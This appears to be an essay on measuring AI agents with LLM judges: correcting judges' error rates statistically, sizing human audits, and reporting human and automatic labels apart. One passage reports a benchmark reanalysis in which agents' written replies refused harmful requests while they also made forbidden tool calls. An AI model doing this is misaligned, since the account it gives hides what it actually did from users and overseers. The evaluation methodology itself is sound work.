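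*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long data-analysis sessions, in which a user makes about 33 requests and later ones depend on earlier results. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer. To check the judge, three people each read 150 answers, 450 in total, without seeing its verdicts. The judge had passed 225 of these answers and failed 225. The human reviewers rejected 22 of the passed answers and accepted 9 of the failed ones.

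People accepted 212 of the 450 answers, or 47%, but that isn't the agents' success rate, because the sample contains as many passes as fails by design. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the corrected rate is

p × 203/225 + (1 − p) × 9/225.

At p = 0.40 this gives 0.361 + 0.024 = 0.385, so the judge was slightly too generous. At p = 0.10 it gives 0.090 + 0.036 = 0.126, so the judge was too strict. The correction changes sign where false passes and false fails cancel out, which is where 22p = 9(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.29. (The paper's table of results has 229 passes and 221 fails, not 225 of each, which would move this point to 0.30.)

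The standard error at p = 0.40 is

√(0.40² × 0.902 × 0.098 / 225 + 0.60² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 225) ≈ 0.011,

if the answers are independent and p comes from a very large number of verdicts. The 95% interval runs from about 36% to 41%, so it includes the uncorrected 40%. A random sample of 450 human labels, with no judge, would have a standard error about twice as large. A good judge is therefore very useful here, even though the correction itself is small.

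The method assumes that the auditors took separate random samples of the passes and the fails, both from the set of answers whose rate they want to estimate. Xu and colleagues also balanced their sample across six subject areas and five models, so an exact calculation would need weights for subject area and model too.

### Working back from the grader's error rates

Epidemiologists faced this problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978.

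Suppose a share π of runs contains a defect. The grader flags a share s of the defective runs (its sensitivity to defects) and clears a share c of the sound ones (its specificity). The defect rate it reports is then

r = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c),

and solving for π gives

π = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

*Catching One in Five* applies this correction to a gate that reports defects in 10% of runs and has a sensitivity of 0.2. With perfect specificity, the true rate would be 0.10/0.20 = 50%. With a specificity of 0.95, it would be 0.05/0.15 = 33%. With a specificity of 0.90, it would be zero, since false alarms alone would account for the 10%. The study presents these figures only as an illustration, because nobody had measured the gate's specificity and the 0.2 came from counting patterns instead of runs.

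The formula can't correct the result of a gate that reports no defects. With r = 0, the numerator is c − 1, so the answer is zero or negative however many defects people have found. If the gate can't detect the defects in question, it would report zero whether 1% or 90% of the runs were defective. Then s = 0 and c = 1, and the formula becomes 0/0.

The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. At J = 0.15, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the estimated true rate by almost seven points.

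The correction can matter even with a good grader. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The raw match rate was about 20% for pairs of AI reviewers and 5% to 8% for pairs that included a person. The formula barely changes the 20% rate but lowers a 5% rate to about 2%, because most of the matches at that rate would be false alarms.

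### Why the two corrections can disagree

Reweighting uses the share of answers passed by the judge that are right, while Rogan and Gladen's formula uses the share of right answers that the judge passes. If the audit is representative of the set of answers, both methods give the same result for that set.

Reweighting and the formula can disagree when applied to a different set of answers. Suppose the LongDS-Bench audit describes a pool in which the judge passes 40% of answers and, after reweighting, passes 93.8% of the correct ones and fails 93.6% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the judge passes only 10% of a much weaker agent's answers. Reweighting with the old audit raises the estimate of that agent's true rate to 12.6%, while the formula lowers it to about 4%.

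The lower figure seems more plausible if the judge is as likely to pass a wrong answer, or fail a right one, from the new agent as from the others. An agent that is usually wrong gives the judge many chances for a false pass and few for a false fail, so a larger share of its passes will be mistakes. Human labels on some of the new agent's answers would test this assumption about the judge.

The raw counts from a balanced audit need to be weighted before they are used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. For the LongDS-Bench pool, unweighted counts would give a corrected rate of about 36% instead of 38.5%, because the balanced sample contains too many passes.

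### Adding back the average mistake

Prediction-powered inference estimates the true pass rate without needing the grader's error rates. It takes the automatic pass rate on the unaudited runs and adds the average difference, human label minus automatic label, on the audited runs. The difference is −1 for a false pass, +1 for a false fail and 0 when the labels agree. If the auditors chose their runs at random, the estimate is right on average, whatever mistakes the grader makes.

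In a hypothetical example, a grader labels 2,200 runs and people label a random 200 of them. The grader passes 72% of the other 2,000. In the audit it passes 140 runs and people pass 120, with 32 false passes and 12 false fails. The average difference is (12 − 32)/200 = −0.10, so the estimate is 0.72 − 0.10 = 62%. Its standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 2000 + (44/200 − 0.10²) / 200) ≈ √(0.00010 + 0.00105) ≈ 0.034.

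Over 90% of the variance comes from the audit, so more automatic labels would barely help. The other methods give these results on the same invented data:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels alone | 72% | 1.0 | 70% to 74% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | 3.5 | 53% to 67% |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 64% | 5.6 | 53% to 75% |
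| Prediction-powered inference | 62% | 3.4 | 55% to 69% |
| Reweighting by the grader's verdict | 61% | 3.0 | 55% to 67% |

The automatic labels give the narrowest interval, but it doesn't overlap with the interval from the human labels. Prediction-powered inference is only slightly more precise than using the human labels alone, because the grader was wrong on 22% of the audited runs. Reweighting is more precise, but the automatic labels still add only as much precision as about 70 more human labels would.

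Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain this ordering in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula unless the judge is perfect. A refined version, PPI++, gives the automatic labels less weight when they are less informative. For pass/fail labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as reweighting by verdict, and no standard method can do better under the same assumptions.

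Their test on real data is less encouraging about the judges. They took 1,401 comparisons in which people had chosen between two chatbots' replies, kept 10% of the human choices for each of three pairs of chatbots, and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. The 90% intervals from Rogan and Gladen's formula had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average widths were 0.35 to 0.44 with prediction-powered inference, and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and reweighting.

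However, the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval about 0.25 wide from the same 41 to 49 human labels without any judge, so the judges seem not to have narrowed the interval. They were weak on this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and people's preferences between chatbots are harder to predict than whether a reservation exists.

Prediction-powered inference still gives a reasonable estimate when the automatic labels carry no information. If a gate never flags anything, the automatic defect rate is zero and each difference between the human and automatic labels equals the human label, so the estimate is the defect rate that people found in the audit.

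### Each system needs its own error rates

Auditing each system separately can change how the systems rank, but a correction that uses the same error rates for all of them can't, because it rescales every score in the same way.

*LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding facts in an agent's past conversations, using an LLM judge to check the answers against references. Three experts then reviewed all the judge's labels for every method and decided by majority vote. On the LoCoMo benchmark, with 12 methods and 314 questions, they overturned 294 of 3,768 labels, and in 293 of those the judge had failed a correct answer. The judge had trouble with answers that differed from the reference only in form, such as "3" versus "3 weddings", and with phrases like "last week" that pointed to the right date.

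Every method's score rose, but by between 4 and 11 points:

| Method | Judge's score | False fails | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LazyMem, 32B model | 0.69 | 18 | 0.75 |
| LazyMem, 4B model | 0.68 | 22 | 0.75 |
| NanoMemory | 0.68 | 13 | 0.72 |
| Plain search, top 20 messages | 0.67 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Plain search, top 50 messages | 0.66 | 25 | 0.74 |
| LightMem | 0.47 | 36 | 0.58 |

After the audit, NanoMemory, which had been level with the smaller LazyMem model, fell behind both versions of plain search. The two LazyMem versions still ranked highest, excluding a reference method that received the correct evidence. Their lead over plain search is now about one point, or roughly three questions, which is too small to conclude much from.

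By these figures, the judge accepted about 94% of NanoMemory's correct answers but only about 80% of LightMem's. Someone who audited only NanoMemory and applied the judge's error rates from that audit to LightMem would have corrected LightMem's score to about 0.50 instead of 0.58.

The error rates also differed between benchmarks. On LongMemEval, which uses the same judge model with a different prompt, the experts found 18 false fails and 16 false passes in 1,300 labels, so the errors nearly cancelled out. None of the 34 errors was in LazyMem's 200 labels, though at the other methods' error rate there would have been about six. The experts could see the judge's verdict, and Yu and colleagues don't say whether they also knew which method had produced each answer.

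Correcting one agent's score with the judge's error rates on another agent can do more damage than leaving the scores uncorrected. Suppose agents A and B both have a true success rate of 60%. The judge passes 90% of each agent's successes, but it rejects 60% of A's failures and 80% of B's. The raw scores are then 70% for A and 62% for B. Correcting both with A's rates gives 60% for A, which is right, and (0.62 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50 = 44% for B. The false gap doubles from 8 points to 16 because the formula divides it by J, which is 0.50 here.

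Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two judges marked exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores reversed a biology comparison, and the confidence interval excluded the correct direction. In mathematics, where each judge's J was more similar for the two models, the corrections worked fairly well.

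Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before sharing human labels across systems. This removes much of the reduction in human labeling, because the check itself requires human labels on every system. But skipping it means assuming that the judge treats all systems alike, which can be badly wrong, as it was for the contradiction judge that penalized agents for reporting errors.

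### How many human labels are enough

For prediction-powered inference, a rough answer depends on how often the grader and people disagree. If they disagree on a share d of runs and the auditor wants a 95% interval of plus or minus h, the audit needs about

m ≈ 3.84 × d / h²

runs, assuming plenty of automatic labels. For an interval of plus or minus 5 points, that is about 340 runs at 22% disagreement and about 110 at 7%. Comparing two systems to the same precision takes about twice as many for each, because both estimates contribute error. (Repeated attempts at the same tasks call for a larger audit.)

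Rogan and Gladen's formula needs an interval that allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity, since the audit only estimates them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide one. Write p for the grader's pass rate on n runs, θ for the corrected success rate, and q₁ and q₀ for the shares of successes and failures that the grader labels correctly. If people pass m₁ of the audited runs and fail m₀, the variance is approximately

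[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

With unlimited automatic labels the first term disappears, but the other two remain.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels produce an interval narrower than 0.1. The judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and it passes 30% of the test answers. This case is unusually easy, because the judge would pass 30% of the answers if every one were wrong. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the interval can't extend below that.

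If the same judge passed 50% of answers, the corrected rate would be 33%, and an interval of that width would require about 880 human labels, half on correct answers and half on wrong ones. Without a judge, about 340 human labels would give an interval of the same width. Concentrating the audit on wrong answers, as Lee and colleagues suggest, would reduce the 880 to about 700, though auditors usually don't know which answers are wrong until they read them.

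The formula remains valid when the audited runs contain a different proportion of successes from the test runs, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same. This makes it attractive for reusing an old audit, but Fiedler's biology results are a reason to check the error rates first.

A company deciding whether to release an agent may only need to know whether its failure rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert this limit into the failure rate the judge would report for an agent exactly at the limit, then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty. One of their simulations uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels, a limit of 25% and a 5% risk of approving an agent that exceeds it.

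Suppose the judge flags 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If an agent's true failure rate is exactly at the 25% limit, the judge would flag 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of its runs. If 25 of the 100 audited runs are failures, the margin for uncertainty is about 5 points, so the agent passes only if the judge flags less than 25% of runs. That corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. With the 100 human labels alone, the agent would pass with a measured failure rate below about 18%. Adding the 10,000 judge labels raises the passing threshold by about one point, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit.

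In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered inference usually approves more deserving agents than their own test does. They still prefer their test because it shows what kind of mistake the judge makes. They describe its 5% risk as guaranteed, but the proof includes an extra error term that shrinks only as the samples grow, and they warn that the approximation may fail when audits are very small or failures are rare. They also advise against using the same human labels to choose the judge and to measure its error rates, because the judge that looks best on those labels may have been partly lucky.

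According to *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), Dorner and colleagues proved that correcting a judge's bias can save at most half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it grades. This is a problem for anyone using today's best model to grade similarly capable models. The LongDS-Bench judge avoided this problem because it had the reference answers, which made it right about 94% of the time, while none of the agents averaged 50%.

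## How to report human and automatic labels separately

An audit can make a published score less accurate if the human labels go into the same column as the grader's.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and the grader passes 60. The developers suspect that the grader is too strict, so they have people read the 40 failures. The reviewers correctly change 10 of these to passes, which raises the published score from 60% to 70%. But nobody read the 60 original passes, and 12 of them were wrong. The true score is 60 − 12 + 10 = 58%, so the published score was 2 points too high before the audit and 12 points too high after it.

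People can easily do this in good faith, because a surprising failure makes a developer want to read the transcript and a pass rarely does. In a single column, the 10 new passes look the same as the other 60. Separate columns would have exposed the problem:

| | Grader passed | Grader failed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 60 | 40 |
| Runs that people read | 0 | 40 |
| Labels that people rejected | unknown | 10 |

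The zero means that this audit could only raise the score. If the reviewers were right about the 40 failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

The reviewers could have learned much more from the same amount of reading by checking 20 random passes and 20 random failures. They would have found about 4 false passes and 5 false fails, giving an estimated success rate of 0.60 × 16/20 + 0.40 × 5/20 = 58%.

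*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two automatic judges on 990 items from existing test sets. Reviewers reread every item on which at least one judge disagreed with the supplied label, plus a control sample of items on which both judges agreed with it. The study reports the judges' accuracy against the supplied labels and against the human labels separately.

### A record for each run

The safest rule is that no label ever overwrites another. This is a possible record for the invented customer who cancelled because she was ill:

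| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Airline task 17, attempt 3 |
| Status | Graded |
| Automatic label | Fail |
| Grader version | Judge model and date, prompt version 4, task data version 2 |
| Grader's input | A saved copy of the exact text, with tool results cut at 600 characters |
| Grader's reason | Nothing shows that insurance covered the cancellation |
| Human label, person A | Pass |
| Human label, person B | Fail |
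| Adjudicated label | Pass, decided by A and B together |
| Reason for the change | Her insurance is at character 900 of the reservation record, and B overlooked it |

The record should include the text the grader received, because a description of that text can be wrong, as it was in the prompt for Im's judge. It should also point to the agent's saved outputs, since nobody can re-score a run without them.

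A report needs to identify the person or model that decided each adjudicated label. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three AI judges sorted 249 coding attempts into categories. They disagreed on 145, which went to GPT-6 Astra for "adjudication". That is a reasonable procedure, but a reader who saw only that word might assume a person had settled those cases.

Human labels need an "ambiguous" option, and the results must keep those cases separate. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a human rater and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for one agent, but it counted cases the rater couldn't decide as agreement with the judge. Reporting these cases separately would let readers judge how much they affected the kappas.

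Each person's label is also worth keeping after adjudication, because the final labels alone aren't enough to calculate the measure proposed in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026). This measure compares a judge with every individual rater and gives more weight to items on which people agree closely. A score of 0 means the judge does no better than random scoring, and 1 means it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

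### Runs without a grade

An ungraded run should have an empty automatic label and a status that says why it wasn't graded, such as "agent crashed", "ended before grading" or "grader's reply unreadable". Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already makes this possible. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, a team can save runs unscored and grade them later. A usage guide on SkillsMP shows that Inspect can also store an author and a reason with an edited score.

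Even a small number of missing verdicts can affect a comparison. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow norms of research integrity, used two judges on 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 gave a usable verdict on 99.50% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.47%. On a sample that people had also labeled, Claude agreed with the human majority slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did (91.5% vs. 90.8%), but Claude's figure covers 973 responses and GPT-5.5's covers 997. If the 24 missing verdicts counted as errors, Claude's agreement would drop to about 89% and GPT-5.5 would be ahead. Excluding missing verdicts and counting them as errors are both defensible, and a reader who has both counts can do either.

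### The results table

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *HippoCamp*, a benchmark for agents that search personal files, save a detailed record for each question and a separate summary. The summary for an audited benchmark could look like this. It uses the invented 2,200 graded runs from the discussion of corrected estimates, plus another 100 that never reached the grader:

| Measure | Runs | Result |
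|---|---|---|
| Graded fraction | 2,300 | 96% |
| Automatic pass rate, all graded runs | 2,200 | 72% |
| Automatic pass rate, audited runs | 200 | 70% |
| Human pass rate, audited runs | 200 | 60% |
| Corrected estimate, all graded runs | 2,200 | 62% (95% interval 55% to 69%) |

The 72% and the 60% describe different sets of runs, so the table also gives the automatic rate on the audited runs. On those runs, the human and automatic rates differ by 10 points, and the difference comes only from the labels. The corrected estimate needs its own line that names the method (here prediction-powered inference), because it is not a count of labels assigned to individual runs.

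The estimate does not cover the 100 ungraded runs. The rate for all 2,300 runs would be about 59% if every ungraded run had failed and about 64% if every one had passed.

A second table shows the disagreements on the 200 audited runs:

| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 108 | 32 |
| Grader: fail | 12 | 48 |

If the auditors drew extra runs from rare groups, they should publish these raw counts along with the weights. Each type of judgment needs its own version of both tables, and so does each system in a comparison, since graders can treat systems differently. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with people, plans a human audit with a separate row and agreement statistic for each quantity that an LLM judge scores.

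A report should give the agreement between human raters alongside their agreement with the automatic judge. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, does this for 48 samples that two of its authors scored without seeing the judge's scores. The two raters were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of the samples, but the judge was within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8%. Without the first figure, a reader might attribute the second to a vague rubric.

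### Close averages can hide weak agreement

Publishing only the pass rates can hide disagreements between a grader and a person. Each could pass half of the runs, and they could still disagree about every one.

Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, report a milder real case. They built JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored its answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness (whether the policy documents supported the answer) and for correctness:

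| Measure | People's average | Judge's average | Same score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 28 of 39 | 0.400 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 18 of 43 | 0.144 |

The judge's average groundedness score differs from the people's by only 0.035, but its score differed from their combined score on 11 of 39 answers. The judge scored some answers higher than the people did and others lower, and these differences mostly cancelled out in the average. All three people gave the same groundedness score on 89.7% of the answers, so the question wasn't especially vague.

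The judge understated how much correctness the university app loses by running a quantized model, which stores its numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. People scored the quantized model 1.240 for correctness and a full-precision version 1.434, a difference of about 0.19. The judge scored the quantized model 1.442 and the full-precision one an average of 1.481 over three runs, a difference of only 0.04. A university that relied on the judge would think the cheaper setup was almost as accurate.

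The two versions also ran on different providers and partly different software, so quantizing may not explain the whole loss. The benchmark is also small. But whatever caused the loss, the judge missed most of what people saw.

### Liu's checks on the grading software

After auditing HAL and tau2-bench, Liu proposed several additions to leaderboards, most of which would take only a few lines of code.

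The simplest figure to report is the graded fraction. Liu suggests that HAL's Generalist entry should have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". Readers would then have asked about the other 49% before concluding that general-purpose agents do badly at airline customer service.

Each logged action should also be labeled as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. The grader should replay the reference answer in a separate environment, or at least log its actions in a separate list. Liu tested the effect of logging the grader's actions with the others by replaying archived airline records that had at least two reference actions, not counting any that only ended the conversation. Replaying the full lists reproduced the stored reward in 70% of these records, and removing the grader's actions raised this to 92%.

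Evaluators should report each score with the versions of the grading software and task data that produced it. When maintainers re-grade old runs, they should publish every verdict that changed. One tau2-bench release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and its release notes listed the fixes without a warning that old and new scores weren't comparable. Re-grading four older files changed their scores by between −7 and +2.5 points and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The banking update included a before-and-after table, so readers could see why Gemini 3 Flash had moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

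Liu also wants re-grading software to stop when too many replayed tool calls return results that differ from those in the original run. This check would have prevented the telecom bug from producing any scores.

A report also needs to name the specific LLM judge it used, because changing the judge can change a score by several points. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the default judge for the *ATOD* conversations with Qwen3-32B, their system's accuracy on complex conversations rose by 1 point while its F1 score fell by 3.4.

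Finally, corrections should be stored with the data. Liu wants an archive to include a software-readable file of known errors that gives the records each error affects and the rule for correcting them.

(Liu has a similar check for costs, which is to print the ratio between the cost of all logged calls and the cost of the outermost calls alone. A ratio of exactly 2 suggests double counting. HAL listed one Claude Opus 4.1 entry at $149.98 when the real cost was $74.99.)

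These checks find faults in the grading pipeline, but they can't show that a verdict is wrong. The judge that passed the forbidden airline cancellation could have had a graded fraction of 100%, a fixed version and a perfectly labeled log. Finding its error required comparing its verdict with those of another grader or of people.

### Rollout cards

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, propose a standard package to publish with each score. "Rollout" is another word for a run. The package contains:

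- the full record of each run, including failures and the files the agent produced;
- a list of the reporting rules, meaning the procedures that turned those records into scores;
- a "drops manifest" for each score, which states the data it used and the runs or fields it left out;
- a note on anything withheld from the public release, and why.

The drops manifest addresses a common problem. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular repositories and sorted their scoring methods by how they handle failed runs. In 31 cases the software dropped failures without a visible count, in 11 it absorbed them into the score, and in 9 it logged them separately from the score. If an agent passes 40 of 100 runs and crashes in 20, dropping the crashes gives a pass rate of 50%, while counting them as failures gives 40%.

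SWE-agent and Agentless were both run with GPT-4o on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no patch on 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none on 4. The gap between their scores is 15.6 points if a missing patch counts as a failure and 13.3 if each agent's score leaves out the tasks where it submitted no patch.

Masters and colleagues emphasize a larger effect of 20.9 points, from a benchmark based on data-science competitions. The same submissions pass 34.2% of the time if they must beat the median competitor and 13.3% if they must win a gold medal. A gap is expected because a gold medal is harder to win, but it is still a problem if a paper reports a "pass rate" without saying which rule it used.

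Full records also let people answer new questions without running the agents again. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed the public results of GAP, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. The agent's written reply was safe in 4,855 samples, but in 1,002 of these the agent also made a forbidden tool call. The reply openly refused the request in nearly all of those 1,002 samples. A table that reported only on the replies would not have shown these tool calls.

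A rollout card lets others apply a different rule to the same runs, although, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't stop anyone from choosing the most flattering one.

### What the log-analysis papers ask for

Kirgis and colleagues ask evaluators to save the grader's input, rubric and decision, and to check automatic labels against human labels on runs that they didn't use to write the rubric. They also want a public register of the known problems with each benchmark. A register would have saved them some work, since they found out only afterwards that another team had already reported many of the same airline faults.

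In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) call the original task scores "primary" and anything learned from later log analysis "secondary". This distinction is useful for reporting because a secondary label can explain a primary one without replacing it. A run could keep its primary "fail" and have a secondary label showing that the agent refused the task.

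Following their advice on checking a judge would also prevent the one-sided correction, because reviewers would read some of the runs the judge didn't flag, ideally without knowing what the researcher hopes to find. The team should repeat the check whenever it changes the judge model.

The guide's own worked example is unclear about which model its F1 score describes. It names GPT-5 as the judge that detects refusals, but the next sentence gives an F1 score of 0.998 for Sonnet 4. The researchers also rewrote one category after looking at the results, then compared the new version with the same validation set. Under Kirgis and colleagues' rule, they should have used fresh runs, because a rubric revised to fit certain runs will tend to look good on them.

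### Readers want one number

A leaderboard needs a number to sort by, and most readers will remember only one, so it makes sense to choose a headline number, preferably before seeing the results. The other columns can still appear beside it. If every system has been adequately audited, the corrected estimate with its interval is the natural headline number.

Often only some systems have had a human audit. Sorting by the corrected estimate where it exists and the automatic rate elsewhere would mix two different measures in one ranking. It would be better to sort all systems by the automatic rate, label it as automatic, and show the corrected estimates beside it.

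Human and automatic scores can be reported in separate columns without complicating the message. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve information for personal agents, compares the two in one table. The automatic judge was stricter than people throughout, but both sets of scores ranked the systems in the same order. Readers who want only the ranking can use either column, and the agreement between the two gives them a reason to trust it.

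### Human labels cost too much

Much of a good report requires no human labeling, because the software supplies the graded fraction, the grader version, the saved input and the author of each action. A team that can't afford an audit should leave the human columns empty, so that readers at least know nobody checked.

A small audit can also be worthwhile. At 8 to 20 minutes per transcript, as in two of the audits described earlier, two people would need 13 to 32 hours in total to label 48 runs each. The PAST-Bench audit was this size, and its 68.8% figure has a margin of roughly 13 points either way. The figure is too imprecise for a fine correction, but it is enough to show that the judge agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

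*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a way to avoid unnecessary labeling. Its intervals remain valid however often the auditor checks them, so the auditor can stop once the result is precise enough. In simulations with audit rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, the intervals stayed valid even when the judges were biased or made the same mistakes as each other. As with prediction-powered inference, this protection against judge errors comes from choosing the audited items at random, so the only effect of a poor judge is a longer audit.

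However, 5% was about 500 human labels in those simulations. On a benchmark with 200 runs, it would be 10, which is too few to learn much about any grader. Teams should plan audits by the number of labels rather than the percentage.

Kirgis and colleagues answer the cost objection by arguing that researchers learn more from reading a few logs closely than from paying for extra runs. They give no figures, but this seems right when the grader is the main source of doubt, because it would repeat its errors on the extra runs.

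An audit is more useful if others can check it. Chen and colleagues published the random seed they used to choose their 272 Brain Researcher items, along with the full sheet of graded results. Anyone who doubts the 96% agreement can confirm that the sample was random and reread the items.

### Detailed records can expose the answers

This is the most serious of the three objections. A grader's input often contains the reference answer, and a reviewer's reason for changing a label may reveal it too. If either ends up in a future model's training data, the benchmark no longer measures that model's ability. Transcripts may also contain private information.

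HAL encrypts its archives, but its public decryption script contains the passphrase. The encryption probably keeps the text out of automatic web collection, but anyone who wants the answers can still get them. This access also let Liu find the missing grades.

Masters and colleagues propose labeling each release as a full, redacted or restricted record, a derived extract, or a description without the underlying data. The label would come with a list of what is missing and why. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators access to records that can't be made public.

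A team can publish the results table for everyone, because the counts, versions and rates don't show how to solve the tasks. It can give the run records to outside auditors and release the full records once it retires the tasks.
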